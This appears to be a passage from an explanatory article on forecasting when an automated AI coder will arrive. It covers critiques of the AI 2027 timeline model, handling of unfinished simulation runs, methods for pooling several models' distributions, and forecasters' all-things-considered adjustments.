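The results depend heavily on *k*. In the simplified model, with a doubling time of five months and 18 doublings to go, the milestone is 90 months away if *k* is 1, about 70 if *k* is 0.97, and about 43 if *k* is 0.9. METR reports that changing the corresponding input in the AI Futures Model can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other inputs held fixed, switching to exponential growth moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the faster doubling time of about four months.

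The argument for a *k* below 1 is that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if AI can ever do every coding task that a human can, however long the task takes the human. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Lifland adds that long projects rely on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns these skills for a one-year project may need little more to handle a two-year project.

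A physicist who commented on the model argued that a finite system can't have an infinite horizon. He thought an AI with a horizon of 10 or 200 years could be far better than any human, and that its horizon could then keep growing exponentially to 1,000 years and beyond. He compared this to chess programs, which overtook humans long ago but are still not infinitely strong.

The two sides are partly using different definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says its definition is relative to humans, so an infinite horizon requires only that an AI succeed often enough on tasks of every length, not that it solve infinitely difficult problems. That answers the objection about finite systems, but it doesn't settle how soon growth will speed up, because the curve could stay close to exponential for years and bend sharply later.

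Lifland's intuition is that doublings get easier at a faster rate once tasks are long. Before checking what this implied for the model, he estimated a *k* of about 0.93 by comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. He kept *k* constant in the model, with a median of 0.92, because he hadn't found a better curve that was equally simple. This probably makes growth accelerate too early in the simulation and too little later on.

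Disagreement about *k* affects the early percentiles most. The original *AI 2027* model gave a 45% weight to runs with faster-than-exponential growth. If the earliest arrivals all come from those runs, the 10th percentile of the whole forecast is roughly the 22nd percentile of those runs alone, and the other 55% of runs have almost no influence on it.

### The 15-nanosecond test

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the accelerating curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction, *k*, of the time the last one took, so an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite period. That period is *D*/(1 − *k*), where *D* is the first doubling time, and it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The accelerating runs of the *AI 2027* model used a *k* of 0.9 and a central doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon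 became infinite after 45 months. At the ends of the model's 80% range for the doubling time, it became infinite after 25 or 90 months.

A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast for the superhuman coder still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035. Another commenter objected that the model still gave roughly a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year, even when starting from an AI that could do essentially nothing.

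The arithmetic explains why the early part of the forecast barely moved. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 working years, which was Lifland's estimate at the time, the change has these effects before any speed-up from AI research:

| Growth | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (*k* = 1) | 73 months | 234 months |
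| Faster than exponential (*k* = 0.9) | 37 months | 45 months |

A starting point 60 billion times lower delays the exponential run by more than 13 years but the accelerating run by only eight months.

The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI must have much slower doublings. Changing both moves the whole curve to the right. With a *k* of 0.9, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and getting back to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

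This answer works for a hypothetical in which AI really is that weak. It is less helpful if METR has mismeasured today's AI, because the doubling time has already been observed. If today's true horizon were lower by a factor of 2.3, the error that ErnestScribbler found plausible, the accelerating run would arrive about one month later and the exponential run more than five months later. Errors in the level of the horizon therefore barely affect the accelerating forecast, but only because it depends so heavily on *k*, which is mostly a guess.

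### What else the critique found

The *AI 2027* model also treated some uncertain inputs as known. Every run began from the same 15-minute horizon, and every accelerating run used the same *k* of 0.9. The percentiles therefore reflected uncertainty about whether growth would accelerate, but not about the starting horizon or how sharply growth would accelerate. Even the runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speed-up from AI research to all of them.

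When titotal ran the model's equations backwards, the results implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up research by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project attributed this mismatch largely to a bug.

The project's second and preferred method began with the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation drew its dates from ranges the forecasters set themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve informed these judgements. Adjusting a fitted curve is reasonable when the data are sparse, but readers could easily have thought the simulation's range came from the benchmark scores.

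The critique also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit but disagreed that this made the model useless, since the alternative was to rely on intuition alone. Moss later used a more formal method and also found that many curves fit. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside assessment, praised the challenge but found that it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

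The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems they had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the model for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own medians had been later than the original model's, and the AI Futures Project lists them as 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Kokotajlo.

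With every input at its median, the December 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the *AI 2027* model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this difference to a weaker effect from early automation, and about one year each to revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. It says changes to the model mattered more than new evidence.

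The new distribution gave only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median, so changing the model moved that date from the 50th percentile to the 9th. A Monte Carlo range does not capture this kind of shift, because it covers uncertainty about the inputs but assumes that the equations are right.

### Runs that never reach the milestone

Some runs end before the milestone arrives, and how a forecaster counts them can change the reported percentiles. An earlier model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provides a clear example. His Full Takeoff Model estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do all human work, then simulates investment, chips and research until companies get there. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch coded the model and ran the simulations. With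 Davidson's original inputs, they gave these dates for AI to automate the whole economy:

| Percentile | Year |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 |
| 10th | 2029.6 |
| 20th | 2032.7 |
| 50th | 2043.3 |
| 80th | 2070.3 |
| 90th | 2100 or later |
| 99th | 2100 or later |

The economy became fully automated before 2100 in 89% of runs. The other 11% have no date, but they still count toward the percentiles and are sorted after all the runs that do. What would have happened after 2100 therefore doesn't affect any percentile up to the 89th. The 90th percentile is censored, meaning we know only that it is 2100 or later.

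Leaving out the unfinished runs would make the forecast look earlier and more certain. The 90th percentile of the runs that finished is the 80th percentile of all the runs, so the forecaster would report about 2070 instead of "2100 or later". The median would also move from 2043 to about 2041. The forecast would then estimate when full automation will happen if it happens this century.

The mean is harder to interpret because unfinished runs have no date to average. The results list it as 2051.5. Interpolating between the percentiles gives a mean of roughly 2046 for the finished runs alone, and roughly 2052 if every unfinished run counts as 2100. The published mean therefore appears to use clamping, which moves all the probability beyond a limit onto the limit itself. If the simulation had continued to 2200 and none of the remaining runs had finished, the same method would have raised the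 mean by 11 years without changing the median.

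## How are several models blended into one forecast?

A forecaster who doubts a model's equations may run several models and blend their results into one distribution. Blending requires a weight for each model and a rule for combining the results. When their results differ, the choice of rule can matter more than the exact weights.

### Three ways to combine distributions

The formulas below combine two models with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which add up to one. Extra models just add more terms.

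A linear pool, or mixture, takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. If *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the models' cumulative probabilities at *x*, the blend is

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*)

A simulation can produce this blend by picking one model at random for each run, with the weights as the probabilities. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), Wu and Griffin note that most applications still use this rule. By their formula, the variance of the blend (the square of its standard deviation) is the average variance of the models plus the variance of the models' means around the overall mean. When the models' means differ, the blend is therefore wider than the models are on average.

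The upper tail of a linear pool comes mainly from the model with the heaviest upper tail. If a model with a weight of 20% gives a 10% chance of arrival after 2060, the blend gives at least a 2% chance, even if every other model rules that out.

Quantile averaging combines values instead of probabilities. If *Q*₁(*p*) and *Q*₂(*p*) are the models' values at percentile *p*, the blend is

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*)

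The blended 90th percentile is the average of the models' 90th percentiles. Disagreement between the models moves the centre of the blended distribution but does not widen it. Wu and Griffin, citing Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), say that this rule gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool and that, if the models' distributions share a shape, such as a bell curve, the blend keeps it.

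Quantile averaging doesn't work well if a model includes some chance that the milestone never arrives. If that model has no 90th percentile, the blend has none either, however little weight the model gets. In a linear pool, a model with a 20% weight and a 15% chance of "never" adds three percentage points to the blend's chance of "never".

A logarithmic pool multiplies the models' probability densities, after raising each one to the power of its weight:

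*f*(*x*) = *c* × *f*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(*x*)^*w*₂

The constant *c* makes the probabilities sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, the rule takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds. If one model gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, an equal-weight linear pool gives 25.5% and a logarithmic pool gives about 9%. An outcome keeps much probability in a logarithmic pool only if every model gives it substantial probability, so the tails are usually lighter than in a linear pool. If a single model gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero.

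### Two forecasts of one milestone

Suppose that two forecasters estimate how many years it will take to reach a milestone. Both use lognormal distributions, but the slow forecast is four times as long as the fast one at every percentile. With equal weights, the three rules give these results:

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
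| Fast | 1 | 2 | 4 | under 0.01% |
| Slow | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10% |
| Linear pool | 1.3 | 4 | 12.6 | 5% |
| Quantile averaging | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5% |

The median of the linear pool is four years because the fast forecast has 90% of its probability below that point and the slow one has 10%, which average to 50%. The fast forecast has almost no probability above 12.6 years and the slow one has 20%, so the pool has 10%.

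In both original forecasts, the 90th percentile is four times the 10th. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool keep that ratio, but the linear pool raises it to about ten. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement between the forecasts accounts for 62% of the linear pool's variance. Changing the weights has less effect than changing the pooling method. Giving the slow forecast a weight of 40% or 60% would move the linear pool's 90th percentile to 11.5 or 13.5 years, while switching to the logarithmic pool would move it to 8.

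The linear pool is the right choice if one of the two models is correct and nobody knows which. For example, the fast model might assume that current methods are enough to reach the milestone, while the slow one assumes that another breakthrough is needed. If the two assumptions are equally likely to be true, there is a 5% chance of waiting more than 16 years. The narrower blends would put most of the probability around four or five years, even though four years is at the edge of both models' 80% ranges.

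Quantile averaging makes more sense if the forecasters use essentially the same model, agree about how uncertain it is, and differ only because each has made a separate error in estimating the centre. For example, two teams might have measured today's AI with different sets of tasks. Averaging their estimates cancels some of the error, and the result should be no wider than the original forecasts.

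The result of averaging the models' medians depends on the units. If two models give medians of 2 and 8 years, averaging the years gives 5, averaging their logarithms gives 4, and averaging speeds (milestones per year) gives 3.2 years. A forecaster should use the scale on which errors are equally likely in either direction. If a forecast is as likely to be double the true value as half of it, that scale is the logarithm. Linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer in any units.

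A logarithmic pool suits a forecaster who thinks both models are partly right and wants to concentrate on outcomes that neither rules out. It also gives the same result whether the forecaster updates each model on new evidence before pooling or pools first and then updates.

The main danger of the logarithmic pool is that it gives overconfident forecasts more influence. Suppose the slow forecaster narrowed their 80% range from 4–16 years to 5.7–11.3 without learning anything new. The median of the logarithmic pool would rise from 4 years to about 6, compared with about 5 in the linear pool.

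### Correcting a blend that is too wide

A linear pool of models is generally not well calibrated, even if every model in it is. Wu and Griffin trace this result to Hora (2004). Ranjan and Gneiting showed that under suitable conditions the pool is too spread out, first for yes-or-no forecasts in 2010 and then for full distributions in 2013.

Averaging forecasts ignores the fact that the forecasters had different information. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each receive a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster is calibrated, because events that they rate at 80% happen 80% of the time. When both forecast 80%, the linear pool is also 80%. But the true chance is 94%, because two independent clues both indicate that the event will happen.

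The extra width from blending is less of a problem if the individual models' ranges are too narrow. The *AI 2027* model treated several uncertain inputs as known, so blending it with other models might have improved it by widening its range.

When there are enough past forecasts to compare with outcomes, statisticians can correct the blend directly. For each outcome, they record how much probability the forecast placed below it. If the forecasts were calibrated, these probabilities would be spread evenly between zero and one. If too many fall near the middle, the forecasts were too wide, and if too many fall near the ends, they were too narrow.

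Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, transforms the pool's cumulative probabilities using an adjustable curve. One such curve replaces each cumulative probability *u* with 3*u*² − 2*u*³, which leaves the median unchanged and pulls in both tails. In the two-forecast example, it narrows the 80% range from 1.3–12.6 years to 1.7–9.3 years.

Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time, because a blend's errors can change. They also tried a more flexible curve, which can correct forecasts with several peaks. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, recalibration improved the forecasts' calibration. But accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated, and a poorly chosen correction can make a forecast worse.

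Someone forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive has no comparable record, because the milestone will arrive at most once. Forecasts of next quarter's benchmark scores or revenue could provide one, but a correction that works for three-month forecasts might not work for ten-year forecasts.

### Three routes to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project used a linear pool for its August 2026 forecast, which assumes that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The project ran its model with three ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, based on time horizon, revenue and "coding uplift", and blended the results. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had relied on time horizons alone.

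Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the project assumes that uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. In a simplified version of the method, the wait for an Automated Coder is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and *D* is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

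In the full model, doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the coding. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post quoted the results of Kokotajlo's uplift run from Kokotajlo's forecast page, which gave a 10th percentile of November 2026, a median of October 2027 and a 90th percentile of May 2031.

For the revenue method, the project relates the leading AI company's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then estimate when the index will reach the level that matches that revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon,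 so their median estimate of the current growth rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose their own weights, and the project gives the most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo's weight for it was 49.9%, according to the same reader. The uplift run gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by October 2027. Because the blend is a linear pool, Kokotajlo's blended chance for that date must be between about 25% and 75%, whatever the revenue and time-horizon runs show.

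### Why uplift gets the most weight

The AI Futures Project favours uplift for two main reasons. It is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would correspond to. The project also expects uplift growth to stay closer to exponential, so the forecast depends less on guesses about acceleration.

The simplified formula shows how much the first reason matters, and also what the method gives up:

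| Change to Kokotajlo's median estimates | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32, as in the full model's median case | 25 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. By comparison, the horizon requirements Kokotajlo had considered, one month and 100 years, are ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

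Today's uplift is much harder to estimate. The lowest value in the table comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The highest value is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The project acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. The uplift method therefore makes the finishing point less uncertain but the starting point more so. It probably still reduces total uncertainty, but by less than the narrow range for the required uplift suggests.

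The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The later figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo argues that employees' exaggeration would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had been growing significantly.

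That is true if the surveys are comparable. But the earlier figure was the median among people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from those differences. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he respected Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling time was longer.

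One reader questioned whether uplift is the right measure, because an AI can make programmers many times faster and still be useless without them, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without them. Another commenter replied that uplift is a reasonable measure of how much work remains, because AI is gradually taking over more of it. The first reader then pointed out that an uplift of 32 might still not coincide with the point where AI can work without programmers. Managers might start giving work directly to AI well before uplift reaches 32, or they might still need the best programmers after those programmers pass 32.

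Readers had stronger doubts about revenue. Sales can rise without any improvement in capability, because companies are trying AI out or because financing is generous. Competition can also hold revenue down while capability rises. The project says revenue depends on a company's profit margins and on how much computing power it uses to serve customers, and that the project tries to allow for both factors when choosing its inputs.

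### Does agreement justify more confidence?

All three methods gave similar arrival dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently" and saw this as some reason for more confidence in the result. He therefore made his own forecast slightly more confident than the blend. This was one of several adjustments that he and his co-authors made after blending.

Blending alone could not have produced that extra confidence, because a linear pool, quantile average or logarithmic pool of three identical distributions gives the same distribution back. Agreement between methods narrows a forecast only if they provide separate evidence.

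How much it should narrow depends on whether the methods' errors are correlated. If three estimates are equally uncertain, each with a standard deviation of *σ*, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √((1 + 2*ρ*) / 3)

Averaging three estimates reduces the standard deviation by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

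The three methods have a lot in common, including the forecaster, Kokotajlo, who guessed the inputs for all of them. He says he didn't work out the resulting dates in his head, which rules out deliberately aiming for a date. But someone who already expects an Automated Coder in a year or two could easily find a doubling time or revenue threshold more plausible if it fits that expectation.

The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. The exception was Lifland, who had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

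The methods also use the same model except for how they set the compute requirement, so if the model overestimates the growth of computing power or AI's contribution to research, all three dates will be too early. Every run uses the same estimate of today's uplift to set how much coding AI already does.

On 10 November, less than three months after the August forecast, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted the most important data in that report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Evidence that AI progress is speeding up would bring all three dates forward at once, so their agreement in August did not protect the forecast from such evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact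 points on one graph.

Several methods could also share errors in their data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This directly challenges the time-horizon method. Uplift estimates are based on people's actual work, but mostly on their own reports of it. Revenue is the most independent of the three sources, although the project connects it to the model through a benchmark index.

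The close agreement may be a sign of shared errors. In Kokotajlo's uplift run, the 80% range for the wait was about 3 to 57 months, with a median of 14. If two methods were each that uncertain and their errors were independent, their medians would typically differ by a factor of about three, such as 14 months and 40. The simplest explanation for three similar dates is that the methods share most of their uncertainty, although the agreement could also be a coincidence, or the methods could be more accurate than their ranges suggest.

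Kokotajlo also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. He estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028. These dates are consistent with the other methods' results, but the comparison isn't independent of those methods, because Kokotajlo was the scenario's lead author and the comparison relies partly on the project's own estimates of uplift.

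The agreement still has some value, because a serious mistake in the horizon requirement alone would probably have made the time-horizon date stand out. Convenient answers also weren't the reason the project picked uplift and revenue. In April, a reply to a reader of the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues had already suggested that a solid uplift trend would be significantly better than METR's and that revenue might work too. A modest increase in confidence, like Kokotajlo's, therefore seems reasonable. A large increase would need agreement with models that other people had built with different data and assumptions about how progress happens.

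### Weights from judgement

The best-known early example of judgement-based weights in AI forecasting is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the training with several biological processes, including a human brain's computation over a lifetime and all the computation involved in the brain's evolution. Epoch AI summarises her estimates as running from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime comparison to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution comparison. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and combined them into one distribution.

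A linear pool makes sense here because the comparisons are rival hypotheses. Averaging the logarithms of the two extremes would give 10³⁸ operations, which might be a poor guide to either hypothesis because it is 100 trillion times the lower extreme and one hundred-trillionth of the higher.

In 2023, Epoch reviewed ten published forecasts of transformative or human-level AI, five from models and five based on judgement. Its staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch then averaged its staff's weights.

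Cotra's model got half the total weight among the models, though one staff member gave it 42% and another 83%. Applying three respondents' individual weights to the models' published probabilities gives a 26%, 38% or 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, depending on the respondent.

Epoch warned that the combined model forecast was even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights. Epoch used a linear pool for the models, which gave a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. The 90th percentile is so late because some models put much of their probability centuries away. For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch took the geometric mean of the odds, and the 90th percentile was 2107. Part of the difference arises because the judgement-based forecasts were earlier and closer together before pooling.

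The review also shows how easily a blend can count the same evidence twice. Cotra's personal forecast appeared among the judgement-based ones, although she had derived it from the biological-anchors model. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist whose forecast was also in that group, had drawn on several of the models in the review. Epoch kept the judgement-based forecasts in a separate group, so it did not add them directly to the models, but agreement between the two groups is not independent confirmation because they share sources.

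### Weights from past results

A forecaster with a long record of outcomes can use past accuracy to set the weights. A common measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster can choose the weights that would have given the blend the best average score so far, and can discount older results so that the weights adapt when conditions change. However, Wu and Griffin cite research by Diebold and colleagues (2023) in which a simple average of a few well-chosen forecasters did at least as well as more complex weighting.

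Past accuracy offers limited help in choosing among the three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder. Checking each method's predictions of its own indicator (uplift, revenue or time horizon) against next quarter's data would only test how well the method extends its trend. A method could predict revenue perfectly for three years and still be wrong about what level of revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

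Bayesian model averaging offers a more formal way to learn from data. It starts with a weight for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data that people later observed. With two models, the new weight of the first is

*w*₁*L*₁ / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are those probabilities. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives each of ten independent observations 1.5 times as much probability as the other does. Its weight rises from 50% to 98%.

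That conclusion is right if one of the two models is true. If both are wrong, the method will still put almost all the weight on whichever fits better, and the blend will not account for other possibilities. Wu and Griffin note that Bayesian model averaging is optimal only when the set of models includes the true one. It also adapts slowly when conditions change, because old evidence keeps its full weight.

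If the models give the data nearly equal probabilities, as Moss's growth curves did with METR's results, Bayesian model averaging leaves the weights roughly where the forecaster first set them by judgement. The method also needs models that predict the same data. A model of revenue and a model of time horizons can't be compared this way unless someone extends each of them to predict both.

Despite these difficulties, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, suggests that maintaining several models and comparing or averaging their results may be the most defensible way to model catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and cites the success of Bayesian model averaging in weather forecasting. It argues that agreement between models built on different assumptions increases confidence, while disagreement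 shows which assumptions matter most.

Their reservations matter for timelines too. They leave open how to combine the results systematically. They say that modellers usually assume inputs are independent but can rarely justify this, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others. Above all, there are no past catastrophes of this kind to check the models against. A weather service can learn from each day's outcomes which models to weight more heavily, but forecasters of the Automated Coder can't do this until it arrives, when they will no longer need the forecast.

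Forecasters currently set most of the weights in AI forecasts by judgement, either openly or through their choice of which models to include. Publishing the separate forecasts along with the blend lets readers apply their own weights. The AI Futures Project does this on its website, where visitors can switch between the three methods. In Epoch's review, a reader who trusted only Cotra's model could see that its median was 2052, 37 years earlier than the blend's median.

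## How do forecasters adjust for what the models leave out?

Publishing separate models lets readers change the weights, but no set of weights can correct an error that all the models share. A model with a 90th percentile of 2062 gives a 10% chance of a later date, but that figure holds only if the model is right. The real chance also depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, and on how likely a later date would be if it were.

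To account for what a model leaves out, forecasters often publish a second distribution alongside the model's. This all-things-considered forecast is what they believe after using their judgement to adjust the model's output. The AI Futures Project publishes both, and warns against fully trusting its model or any other.

### Reserving probability for a wrong model

A forecaster can make the adjustment explicit by setting aside a probability *w* that the model is wrong and choosing a fallback distribution for that case. If *M*(*x*) is the model's cumulative probability at *x* and *B*(*x*) is the fallback's, the adjusted forecast is

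*F*(*x*) = (1 − *w*) × *M*(*x*) + *w* × *B*(*x*)

This is a linear pool in which one member is a rough statement of ignorance. The adjusted 90th percentile is the value of *x* at which *F*(*x*) equals 0.9. Rearranging shows where that value lies in the model's own distribution:

*M*(*x*) = (0.9 − *w* × *B*(*x*)) / (1 − *w*)

Take the earlier invented forecast for a 1,024-hour time horizon, which had a median of 24 months and an 80% range of 16 to 36. Suppose the forecaster would expect a wait of about 48 months if the model turned out to be wrong, with an 80% range of 12 to 192 months. With lognormal distributions, the results in months are:

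| Probability that the model is wrong | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 41 | 192 |
| 20% | 25 | 52 | 284 |
| 30% | 26 | 77 | 349 |

A 20% reserve barely moves the median, but it pushes the 90th percentile slightly past the model's original 99th. The 99th percentile becomes almost six times as long. With a 10% reserve, the adjusted 99th percentile is the fallback's 90th, and the model has practically no influence on it.

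The fallback matters as much as the size of the reserve. If the forecaster had centred the fallback on 24 months instead of 48, with a range of 6 to 96, a 20% reserve would have left the median unchanged and moved the 90th percentile only to 41 months. A forecaster might instead believe that the milestone will never arrive if the model is wrong. *B*(*x*) is then zero everywhere, and any reserve above 10% leaves the forecast with no 90th percentile.

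### Three forecasters, three adjustments

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust the model's output after seeing it and explain their reasons in words, but they don't publish a value for *w*.

In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This lengthened the median wait by about a third and the wait at the 90th percentile by more than 60%. His main reason was that the model probably had limitations and mistakes nobody had found yet. He had the same concern about the *AI 2027* model. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 then, while by his account the model's was December 2028, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. He adjusted the new model's forecast less because he and his colleagues had tested the model much more thoroughly.

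His other reason was that the model assumes progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that, but Lifland guessed that modeling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least if companies can't fully rely on AI-generated data.

His evidence that 2030 was the better estimate is weaker than it sounds. Neither date had arrived, so he was comparing his old adjustment with a newer model and his own current opinion. This shows that he instinctively anticipated a correction to the model, but not that the corrected date is accurate.

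Lifland thought some omissions were reasons to expect faster progress. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought that unknown mistakes pointed towards a slower result here too, but that these omissions outweighed them.

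Halstead adjusted probabilities at fixed dates instead of moving percentiles. In August 2026, his weighted mixture of three methods gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that it would not arrive by the later date.

Several of the omissions he listed pointed to earlier dates. For example, the model doesn't use research taste as an indicator, and in preliminary tests Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. The model's inputs also dated from the previous December, and he had since begun to expect more spending on computing power. But he thought that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit its usefulness. He also allowed for unknown problems, which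 he expected to cause delay.

Halstead's cuts are consistent with quite different beliefs about the model. He might have thought it had a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and that if it was, the chance of an Automated Coder would be 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Or he might have thought it had a 50% chance of being slightly wrong, and that the chances would then be 50% and 70%. Both give almost exactly his published numbers, but they would probably imply different probabilities for 2050, so a reader can't extend his forecast without knowing which he had in mind.

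Kokotajlo stayed closer to the model. In December 2025 he noticed that its output conflicted with his intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and he mostly went with the model's output. He had reasons to adjust in both directions. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's time-horizon trend, and he suspected that the recent speed-up came from companies expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) faster than they could sustain. But his intuitions had served him well over the previous decade, and he had private information that pointed to shorter timelines.

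He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. His forecast included a 9% chance of very dramatic developments by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that nobody would have built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) by 2050. The group's forecasts differed widely at the late end. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone, would not arrive until after 2085.

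By August, Kokotajlo was adjusting in the opposite direction. He narrowed the model's forecast for the Automated Coder slightly because the methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier to reflect his comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario, but otherwise left it unchanged. When a forecaster follows a model this closely, readers can trace nearly all of the forecast to stated inputs, but the forecast leaves little room for the model itself to be wrong.

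### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A forecaster can also handle a factor the models leave out by excluding it from the question. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has done this by assuming that neither governments nor AI companies deliberately slow AI development.

The earlier forecasts were ambiguous about such slowdowns. The project's supporting documents implied that its forecasters had allowed for them, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there wouldn't be any. They now consider a conditional forecast more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. A conditional forecast also separates the technical question from the political one, so readers who disagree about the politics can still use it.

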